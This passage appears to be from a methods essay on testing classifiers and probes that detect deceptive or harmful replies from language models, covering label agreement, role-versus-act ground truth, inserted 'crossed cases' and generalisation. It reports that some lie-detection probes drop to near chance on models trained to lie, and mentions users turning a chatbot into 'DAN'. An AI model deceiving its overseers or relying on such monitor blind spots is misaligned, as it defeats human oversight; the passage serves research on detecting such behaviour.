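Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is very common. Milkowski and Weninger's two human coders agreed on 73% of a sample of 50 remarks, and Gemini agreed with the humans on 86%. If equivocation was as common in that sample as among the deceptive remarks in the full dataset, coders who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 84% of the time. Milkowski and Weninger report a kappa of 0.83, but it compares three runs of Gemini with each other, and all three could make the same mistake.

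The data should also contain *crossed cases*, meaning villains who help and heroes who do harm. If the earlier example also included 100 hero runs, 10 of them with a wrongful act, there would be 80 wrongful runs and 120 harmless ones. The act detector would still find all 80 with no false alarms. The style detector would find only 70, because it misses the 10 harmful heroes, and it would still raise 30 false alarms. Yet it would score perfectly against the role label, because it flags all 100 villains and no heroes.

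Crossed cases, in which the reply goes against the prompt, may be rare if models usually follow instructions. Researchers can create more by inserting such replies, as von Klinski and colleagues did. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise paired orders to lie and to tell the truth with both honest and false answers. However, the model might never have written the inserted reply itself, so its internal activity may differ from its activity during a real lie. It is best to keep some naturally occurring cases for the final test, even if there are only a few dozen.

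A final test should also use prompts and models that weren't used in training the classifier, since classifiers that recognised one model's characters did much worse on other models. It should also include lies produced in a different way. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a probe built by Goldowsky-Dill's method had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.85 when prompts told the models to lie, but only 0.52, close to chance, when the models had learned to lie in training. Cooney's own probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The change from prompting to training doesn't fully explain the Goldowsky-Dill probe's poor results, because it also failed when a prompt told a model to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The probe seems to have learned to detect some kinds of instructed lie and not others.

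### When the role label is enough

An experiment that tests only the effect of an instruction can use the role label alone as ground truth, because the label records which instruction the model received. All 100 villain runs count towards that effect, including the 30 harmless ones and any refusals. Researchers still have to measure wrongdoing separately.

The role label is also enough for a program that recognises villain prompts from a model's output. A developer might use the style detector this way to see how often users turn a chatbot into DAN. Starace and Soule's classifiers are another example, since their task was to recover the assigned profile. The label is not enough if the developer uses the same program to decide which conversations contain harm, because the program would flag the 30 harmless villains and pass the 10 harmful heroes.
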